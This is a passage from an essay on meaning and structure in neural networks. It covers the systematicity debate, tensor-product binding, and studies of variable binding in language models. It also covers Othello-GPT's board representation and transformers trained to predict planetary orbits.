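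Giving a language model a robot body does not necessarily connect its words to the world either. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software moves the robot. The success or failure of the movements never changed the language model, so the robot made no difference to whether the model's states refer to anything. In a 2020 experiment, an agent in a simulated room looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax". It then had to pick up the dax, and training rewarded it for taking the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its word "dax" came to refer to those (virtual) objects. Unlike the SayCan model, the agent was trained on results that depended on the objects themselves, as are the newer robot systems they cite.

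Tools can connect a model to things that nobody has described, which more text or testimony cannot do. A text-trained model can inherit reference only to things that somebody has already written about. A user can add to these by typing that their dog Biscuit has a limp, but the model still relies on the user's words. A model working as an agent, however, can list the contents of a folder and find a file that another program created a minute ago and that no person has ever mentioned. If the model then opens the file, sees that it is damaged and repairs it, its states depend on that particular file and help to change it. A live camera can similarly connect a model to a door that nobody has described.

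This looks like a new source of reference and not just more data, at least if the model's training rewarded it for getting such tasks right. But it also makes it less clear what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools, or to a loop of actions that lasts several minutes. For example, the name of the file the model is repairing may be in a log outside the network, and the model may need to reread that log at every step to keep track of the file.

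## Thoughts with parts: whether neural networks need symbols to think "John loves Mary"

A system may have states that refer to John and states that refer to Mary, yet be unable to think that John loves Mary. The thought has to represent who loves whom, because the thought that Mary loves John has the same parts. English marks this difference by word order. A neural network has only patterns of activity, and *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argues that such patterns can't mark this difference unless the network is just the hardware for a classical symbol machine.

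Their argument is about how representations are built, not what makes them represent anything. They could set that question aside because connectionists agreed with them that mental states represent the world.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that both infer A from "A and B". The classical one has a tape, and whenever a string of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The string A&B contains the string A, and the machine's rule uses that fact. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A" when it is active. The "A&B" node has no parts, even though its label does, and relabelling both nodes wouldn't change how the machine runs.

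This matters because human thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Similarly, anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other, which is easy to explain if the thoughts are made of the same parts but mysterious if each is a separate node.

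They found the same pattern in reasoning. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence about four people, can also infer it from one about three. A network with a separate node for each premise could easily make the first two inferences but not the third. They suggested that it could also draw the conclusion only from premises it had acquired on Tuesdays.

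An older argument relied on *productivity*, the capacity to think an unlimited number of different thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn also believed in productivity, but connectionists could reply that people only ever think a finite number of thoughts. The argument from systematicity avoids this reply because it needs only two thoughts.

The network could be repaired by adding nodes for "John as the one who loves" and "Mary as the one loved". This works for the thought that John loves Mary, but not for the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. That thought activates the nodes John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, Mary-as-object, Sally-as-object, "loves" and "hates", but so does the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific nodes, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would remove the confusion, but the network would then need roughly as many nodes as English has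 sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could have structured symbols, since engineers can build a Turing machine out of a network. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of nodes, they have described how the classical mind is wired rather than offered an alternative to it.

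### Replies to the argument

Some connectionists doubted that human abilities are as orderly as the argument requires. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the connectionist revival of the 1980s, pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but which hardly anyone can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow phrases such as "the cat that ate the rat that lived in the house", which also puts clauses inside clauses, so people probably struggle with the other sentence because their memory is limited. The example also bears on productivity rather than systematicity, and it is much harder to find a speaker who understands "John loves the girl" but not "The girl loves John". The claim that animals think systematically is less secure. Fodor and Pylyshyn said they were "prepared to bet" that an animal able to pick out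 a square larger than a triangle could learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square, but they cited no experiments.

A stronger reply is that symbols with parts don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could build a classical machine whose grammar allows JOHN LOVES MARY but never lets MARY come first. To rule this out, a classicist has to add that the grammar treats all names alike. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pressed this point. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that connectionists couldn't simply stipulate that all minds are systematic and had to explain what makes them so. Classicists face the same demand, because parts make systematicity easy to achieve but don't ensure that a mind uses them systematically.

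Others rejected the dilemma. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen such designs that had been proposed as meeting the challenge, and complains that it was generally unclear whether they did. The best-known design is the *tensor product*, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out in 1990.

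### Binding names to roles with tensor products

Suppose a network represents John by the vector (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1). Adding the vectors gives (4, 3) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, so addition alone loses the difference between the two thoughts. Smolensky proposed giving each *role* a vector as well, and combining each name's vector with its role's vector before adding.

We can represent the lover's role as (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved's as (0.8, −0.6). To bind a name to a role, we multiply each number in the name by each number in the role. John's 1 gives the top row of a small grid (0.6 and 0.8), and his 2 gives the bottom row (1.2 and 1.6). We then add the grids for the two people.

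| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary as beloved | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| John loves Mary (the sum) | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| Mary loves John (by the same method) | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

Multiplying each row by the lover's role and adding up the results shows who does the loving in "John loves Mary". The top row gives 3.0 × 0.6 + (−1.0) × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), which is John. Multiplying by the beloved's role instead gives 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 and 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the answer is (3, 1), which is Mary.

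The method works because multiplying the lover's role vector by itself in this way gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so whatever is bound to it comes back unchanged. Multiplying it by the beloved's role vector gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so whatever is bound to that role cancels out. Networks already do the multiplication and addition this requires. A fuller version would have a third role for the verb. It could also represent a thought about a thought by binding a whole grid to a further role, though the grid gets bigger each time.

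Any network that can bind any name to either role can represent both thoughts, as systematicity requires. Whether the grid has parts is disputed. No single number in the "John loves Mary" grid belongs to John, because each one adds a contribution from John to one from Mary. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that writing the sentence "John loves Mary" involves writing "John", whereas the network can produce the sum without the grid for John as lover occurring anywhere. They argued that if that grid doesn't occur, it can't cause anything.

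This requirement seems too strict, because John's contribution can affect what happens without having a place of its own. When two notes sound together, the air pressure at any instant is a single number, yet a tuning fork will respond to one note and not the other. Similarly, if someone subtracts the John-as-lover grid from the sum and adds a Bill-as-lover grid, any process that reads the lover's role will retrieve Bill. Fodor and McLaughlin had a stronger objection, which was that nothing about networks as such requires them to use tensor products. Smolensky had shown that a network could be systematic, but whether one would become systematic by learning was still an open question.

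### Tests with new combinations

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with a simple artificial language in which a network had to translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. They used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. When the test commands were a random sample of all the commands, the best networks got over 99% right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice". The best result on commands that combined "jump" with other words was about 1% correct. Networks also did badly when the correct answer was longer than any in their training. A person who learns a new verb can immediately follow a command to do it twice, so these were the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted.

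The test is now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small and had learned only these commands. Lake and Baroni themselves got very different results in 2023 by changing the training. They gave a small transformer a long series of puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules. A puzzle might show that "wif" means a green circle, "lug" a blue one, and "lug fep" three blue ones, and then ask for "wif fep". Memorising the meanings didn't help, because they changed from puzzle to puzzle. On new puzzles, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistakes. With similar training, it made almost no errors on the "jump" test. It still failed completely when answers were longer than those it had practised.

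The 2023 network had no built-in symbols, so the ability came from training. One could object that Lake and Baroni designed the training to teach exactly this skill. Nobody designs a language model's training to teach it to bind words to roles, so its inner workings are a better test.

### Abstract rules in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, two examples of a pattern made from random words, then an unfinished third. After "lamp river lamp" and "shoe cloud shoe", the correct ending for "pen tree" is "pen", because the rule is ABA. Other prompts used the rule ABB, which would make the answer "tree". Psychologists have used patterns like these to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't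 help with random words, but the model answered 95% of the prompts correctly.

The researchers traced this ability to three groups of *attention heads*, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each example with the words before it and pass on which role it plays, A or B.
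- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

Looking up the value of a variable, as the retrieval heads seem to do, is a basic operation in ordinary programming.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same word played different roles, such as the final "lamp" in "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". When they copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that the other rule would give. When they disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers did comparable damage only when almost all the heads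 were disabled. Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough alignment map can find an algorithm even in a random network, but Yang and colleagues copied the activity directly, so a trained map can't explain their results.

The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two groups of heads also contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

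### What makes a network systematic

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to find out when such mechanisms appear. They averaged the activity at the last word of the example under each rule, then subtracted one average and added the other, much as one might replace John with Bill in the tensor product. The *flip rate* was the proportion of prompts for which the network then gave the opposite rule's answer.

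The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training was. With 200 training examples it was close to zero, and with 100,000 it was 100%. It was zero for networks trained with a vocabulary of only 50 words, but close to 100% for those with 500 or more. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 answered new prompts correctly but had a flip rate of only 5%, so they must have been using some other method. Training them on ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95%, and training them much longer on the original two eventually raised it too, at least partly.

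One of their tests closely resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. During training, some words appeared only in role A and others only in role B, as if a child had heard of John loving people but never of anyone loving John. The test then reversed the roles. When every word had appeared in only one role during training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with much larger vocabularies succeeded.

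The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that might have favoured symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. Even a plain network without attention heads reached 100%. The transformers had symbol abstraction heads like those Yang and colleagues had found in Llama, but they applied the rule differently. Li and Webb don't know how the plain network applies it.

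Fodor and Pylyshyn said that connectionists needed a mechanism to ensure that minds are systematic, and that the only known one was classical architecture. Learning from varied experience now looks like another such mechanism. Networks trained with too little variety had exactly the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected, so learning doesn't guarantee systematicity. But no child hears names in only one role, so varied experience could explain why people are systematic too.

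### Who loves pie

A language model reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to keep track of who loves what. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier research commonly found that models do this by order, marking Ann as the second person and pie as the second food, whatever the names and foods are. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that order is only part of how models do this.

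Researchers gave a model the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They also gave it a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They then replaced the model's activity at the end of the first question with activity from the second run. The model's new answer to the first question indicates what the copied activity contained.

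| What the copied activity might carry | Answer it would produce |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair ("the second one") | jam |
| The name in the question ("the one with Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself | pie |

Nine models, with between 2 and 72 billion weights, used all three signals. In lists of 20 pairs, position largely determined the answer for pairs near the beginning or end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combined the three signals to predict one small model's answer probabilities. Its predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than treating every answer in the list as equally likely.

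Training can also produce something closer to an ordinary program. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs in which a variable might equal a number or another variable, so the network might have to follow a chain of up to four steps to find an answer. At first the network guessed numbers at random. It then relied on a shortcut that favoured the earliest lines of the program, and only later developed a general method for following the chains.

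The evidence from ordinary sentences is more mixed. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how four older models represented sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". In all four, the vector for this sentence was closer to that of "The author saved the lawyer" than to that of "The author was saved by the lawyer". People rated the similarities the other way round. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell from the models' vectors whether two sentences had the same person in the same role. Most scored below 60%, where chance is 50%, but a classifier using one attention head in the model BERT reached 79%.

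The similarity scores don't show that the roles are missing. In the tensor product example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" score about 0.67 on the usual measure of similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, yet one can recover the lover exactly from either vector. The classifiers' weak performance is better evidence that the roles are missing, although the classifiers could read only information stored linearly. Denning and colleagues conclude that the models can extract who did what to whom but give it less weight than people do. None of the four models was trained on human feedback, and all are much weaker than current models.

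### Neither classical nor unstructured

Yang and colleagues think their results partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the model seems to reason abstractly using something like symbols. They also think the results count against the view that such symbols had to be innate. Both conclusions are reasonable. The network binds words to roles, unlike the list of unconnected nodes that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, and it learned to do so without anyone designing the symbols.

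A classicist could say that these networks merely implement a symbol system, as the second half of the dilemma predicts. That would be right if a description in terms of symbols and rules explained everything about how the models think except the wiring. But such a description doesn't explain why a model asked about the tenth pair on a list answers with the eleventh, or why the role of a word carries traces of the word itself. A classicist could blame limited memory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did for people's trouble with nested clauses, but that defence fits less well here because the blurred signal is part of what binds the names to the foods in these models.

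The findings therefore suggest a third kind of system that learns approximate variables and roles to the extent that its training requires them. They support the claim that systematic thought needs structure, but not that the structure must be classical. They don't settle which kind of system the human mind is, because none of these experiments examined a brain.

They also don't help answer the question of meaning. The words in the ABA task are arbitrary, and a head that marks "lamp" as an A needs no information about lamps. In the tensor product, (1, 2) stands for John only because we assigned it to him. A system could bind and retrieve such vectors perfectly even if none of them were about anything. The frog's state, by contrast, may be about food without having any parts.

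### Fodor's doubt about relevance

Fodor thought that classical computation explained systematicity, but he came to believe that it couldn't explain much of the rest of thinking. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that a classical process responds only to the form of the representations it works on, whereas a thought's simplicity and relevance depend on everything else a person believes. His example was the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. The inner sentence has the same form in both cases, so its form can't determine how much it complicates a plan.

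A classical machine could compare the thought with the whole plan, which would be easy if the plan were simple. But almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to almost any other. A detective may solve a murder because of something she knows about tides. If a machine has to check every belief each time it draws a conclusion, it will never finish. If it checks only the relevant ones, it needs some way to pick them out, which was the original problem. Programmers usually rely on rules of thumb, but Fodor doubted these would be good enough, and he didn't think connectionist networks would do any better.

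One reply is that people are not very good at finding relevant facts either. Most detectives would miss the point about tides, and a scientist can overlook a relevant result for years. A theory of the mind has to explain only how people find relevant facts as often as they do, though that is still far too often to be luck.

The progress of AI in mathematics bears on this doubt. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, AI systems had settled long-standing open problems in research mathematics.

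Nobody could find such proofs by trying every combination of known results, so these systems must somehow pick out the ideas worth pursuing from a vast number that aren't. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that no machine could judge relevance well, and against Fodor's pessimism about networks in particular.

The proofs don't refute Fodor's doubt about *classical* machines, because the systems that found them are neural networks. These networks run on digital computers, which manipulate symbols by their form, but those symbols stand for weights and levels of activity. Fodor's doubt was about machines whose symbols stand for the things the machine is thinking about, such as wind or prime numbers. Checking the proofs is the part of the work that best fits his classical picture. Lean, a program that mathematicians use to verify proofs, can check each step by its form without judging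 whether the step was a good idea.

Mathematics is also a favourable case because a mathematician can tell when a proof is finished and correct. A detective has no such test for the best explanation of a murder, nor does a historian explaining a war. Even in mathematics, the experiments on symbols in networks don't yet show how the systems judge relevance. The heads identified by Yang and colleagues complete a three-word pattern, a much simpler task than choosing the right construction for a proof.

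## Othello-GPT: whether a network trained on move lists represents the board

The experiments on names and roles showed how a network can keep track of who loves whom, but not whether its states are about anyone. That kind of question is easier to study with a board game, because the moves so far determine exactly what is on the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, one playing black and the other white. The game starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares the players have filled but not what colour each disc is now.

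In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers and represented each move by a vector of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and its only task was to predict the next token. Nothing in its training described the rules or the board, or stated that C4 is next to B4.

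One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A version trained on roughly 112,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5% of the time. To check that the network wasn't recalling games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

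These results show that the network had learned something general about legal moves, but it might have done so without representing the board. To count as a representation of the board, an inner state should carry information about the board, the network should use that information, and it should be possible for the state to be wrong. A state that only carries information about the board merely correlates with it, as tree rings do with a tree's age.

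### Reading the board with probes

To find out whether the information was there, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the network's vector of 512 numbers at some layer after the latest move, and W is a grid of weights with three rows of 512. Multiplying each number in x by the matching weight in a row and adding up the products gives that row's score. The three rows give scores for "black", "white" and "empty". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all three. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 become about 84%, 11% and 4%, so this probe would predict a black disc.

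They also tried a more powerful probe with a small layer of its own:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across all layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
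| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network encoded the board, but in a complicated, nonlinear form. The untrained network provides a useful check because a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own and might have worked out the board from a record of the moves. If that were the whole explanation, the probe should have done well on the untrained network too, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

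### "Mine" and "yours"

The network's encoding of the board turned out to be simple. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network but labelled the discs "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". The probes' accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6% in the best layer.

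The labels matter because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is. Suppose s is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and t is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour then depends on the product of s and t. It is black when (s, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when (s, t) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear probe can only add a multiple of s to a multiple of t, so its scores for the two black cases always add up to zero, as do its scores for the two white cases. It therefore can't score both black cases above both white ones.

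The linear probe had failed because the researchers chose the wrong categories, not because the network lacked the information. People watching a game see black and white discs, but the rules treat the players alike, so a network doesn't need the colours to predict moves for both. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Clancey had a similar worry about programmers who put their own categories into a machine, but here an experiment could show that the categories were wrong.

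Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that guessing the board from who played on each square and when, while ignoring which discs had changed colour, would be about 80% accurate. In Garg's tests the linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it gave no evidence that the network tracks the colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, which closes over nine-tenths of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the network's activations, so it is hard to see how it could do this unless the network had already computed most of the changes.

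Using a separate probe for each square still treats "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts and looks for a code that combines them, much as Smolensky's method combines names with roles.

### Changing the encoded board

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the network's activity in the middle of a game. They chose a square, say E6, and adjusted the vectors from a middle layer onwards until the probe's output for that square changed from a white disc to a black one. They left the move list unchanged. If the network used the encoded board, it should then predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

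Li and colleagues counted two kinds of error: legal moves the network failed to predict and illegal moves it predicted. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it. They then repeated the test with altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector for the chosen square to the activity in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding an "empty" vector, with an average of 0.02 errors. Adding a fixed vector gives the researcher's method much less scope to produce the effect by itself than the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested.

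The network seems to use the encoded board alongside simpler methods. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. But changing the encoded board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

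### Whether the network can be wrong about the board

The interventions make the network encode a white disc as black, and its predictions then fit a board that doesn't match the moves. Calling this a mistake requires a standard of correctness, which training can provide on functional theories of content. In the random games, every legal move was equally likely, and which moves were legal depended on the board. Training therefore kept the states that encode the board because encoding it accurately improved the predictions. By that standard, a state that encodes a white disc as black fails to perform its function.

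The network also makes errors when no one interferes with it. A player with no legal move has to pass, and the move lists don't record this, so the network has to infer whose turn it is. Garg found that its top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Probes also read the board less accurately near the end. These figures don't show how many bad predictions come from a wrongly encoded board, because the network might encode the board correctly and misapply the rules. Checking whether the illegal moves it predicts would be legal on the board it encodes could help distinguish these causes.

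Bickhard would also ask whether the network can detect its errors. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour encoded for a disc in the fifth layer, and the next layer encoded the original colour again. The original colour stopped returning once they repeated the change in several later layers. Those layers may have restored it simply by combining information from earlier moves that the intervention hadn't changed, which would look like repair without requiring the network to detect an error.

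Cao and colleagues gave the network games containing an illegal move and measured how far its vector shifted from each move to the next. A score based on these shifts ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with a more elaborate method. The network's activity differs somewhat after an illegal move, but they didn't test whether this difference affects what the network does. There is much better evidence that the network's states can be wrong than that the network can detect such errors.

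### Structural resemblance and Newman's objection

So far the argument has treated each square separately. Some philosophers think a whole pattern of states can represent a pattern of things because the two have the same structure. A railway map represents a line partly because its dots are in the same order as the stations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of *place cells* in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this match to find a short way to a goal.

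The main difficulty is that structural matches are very easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had held that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman replied that any large enough collection of things has any structure one likes.

If matching structure were enough for representation, any three objects would represent three stations on a railway line, along with everything else that has the same structure. Say the stations are Ash, Birch and Cedar, in that order, and the objects are a shoe, a spoon and a candle. We can define a relation that holds only from the shoe to the spoon, from the spoon to the candle, and from the shoe to the candle. This relation exactly matches "comes before" among the stations, and we could equally have defined one that starts with the candle. Putnam argues in much the same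 way that a rock runs every program.

Williams, like most supporters of the resemblance theory, answers that the system must *exploit* the match, which requires two things. First, the system's later processing has to respond to the inner relation. Slight differences in colour between the neurons in someone's brain might happen to match something in their environment, but no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, a better match has to help explain the system's success. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help the frog catch prey.

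When Li and colleagues plotted the vectors that their probes of Othello-GPT used for the different squares, neighbouring squares tended to lie near one another and formed a distorted grid. This layout clearly resembles the board, but they didn't test whether the network uses these distances, which may be irrelevant to how it works. A network with random weights also produced a jumbled grid.

The interventions provide better evidence, although they changed only one square at a time. Turning a white disc black affects which moves are legal only along the straight lines through it. The network's predictions changed in almost exactly this way, so its later processing must reflect which squares are in line with each other. That pattern matches the geometry of the board, and the network's success depends on it. I think this meets both parts of Williams's condition, even if the grid of neighbouring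 vectors doesn't.

### A board or a pattern in move lists

Even if a network exploits a structural match, the match might be with the wrong thing. Williams raises this problem for language models trained on text. Their vectors for colour words have a structure similar to that of the colours, but also to that of the statistics of how people use colour words. A model might exploit only the match with the statistics, in which case the match with the colours would be a side effect.

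The same question arises for Othello-GPT, which received only lists of moves. These lists are even less connected to the world than ordinary text is, because a program generated the 20 million random games and no one placed any discs. The moves also determine the board position, so one could say that the network represents only a complicated property of the list.

The altered boards that no legal game can reach count against this reading, because move lists contain no examples of what comes next on such boards. The rules still determine which moves would be legal, and the network's predictions agreed with the rules. This could be predicted by describing the network's states in terms of discs on squares, but not in terms of which moves tend to follow which.

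Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested how much a network's code for the board depends on particular tokens. They trained a network on ordinary Othello mixed with a scrambled version in which each token stood for a different square. The network's codes for the board in the two games had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After one code was rotated to match the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors rotated to match as well as possible. When they gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activity in one layer, it predicted the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly.

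So the network's board code doesn't depend on any particular set of tokens. But the experiment can't show that the code is about wooden boards, since renaming the squares leaves the abstract pattern of a move list unchanged. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts the convention that links each token to a square among the "bridge principles" connecting such a network to the game. People supply that convention, and a different one could connect the same network to a game with the same structure that isn't played on a board.

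This limits what the network represents, but perhaps not by much. Two people can play Othello without a board by calling out squares. They keep track of a position in the game, which isn't a physical object. The evidence about Othello-GPT fits the claim that it represents the position better than the claim that it represents discs or lists of moves.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Success in Othello doesn't show that every network that predicts well has learned what lies behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

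In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force from a small number of examples. This should have been easy if the network already used Newton's law to predict the orbits, but its predictions were poor. They used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fitted those predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

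This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the deepest theory of the subject. It is weaker evidence that the network represented nothing about the planets, since Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very well by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. With a long record of past positions, their transformers fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With only the most recent positions, the transformers developed internal states that represented Newtonian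 forces. Networks can therefore make similar predictions using quite different internal states, and a network's design helps determine which it learns.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on some examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move lists that led to the same board. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one that had never seen a game scored 0.71. The transformer trained on Othello moves was worse at giving different labels to different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. In another test, they trained a network of a different design to report the whole board, and it often got some discs wrong without changing which moves were legal.

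These results are compatible with a probe that reads the board with 99% accuracy, because the two tests measure different things. The probe and the interventions show what a network encodes and uses when it predicts moves, while Vafa and colleagues measured what it relies on when it learns a new task from few examples. A network can encode the whole board and still rely more on the set of legal moves for the new task. If so, it represents the board when predicting moves but doesn't use that representation as a general basis for other tasks in the game, as a human player would.

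Cao and colleagues report that, in earlier work, Vafa and others found that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both lead to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems. Experts play only a small part of the possible games, so a network can often rely on patterns in their play instead of the board. Yet Li and colleagues' probe could read the board from their championship network with over 90% accuracy, so a high probe score alone guarantees little about how well a network represents the board.

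### Maps of space and time

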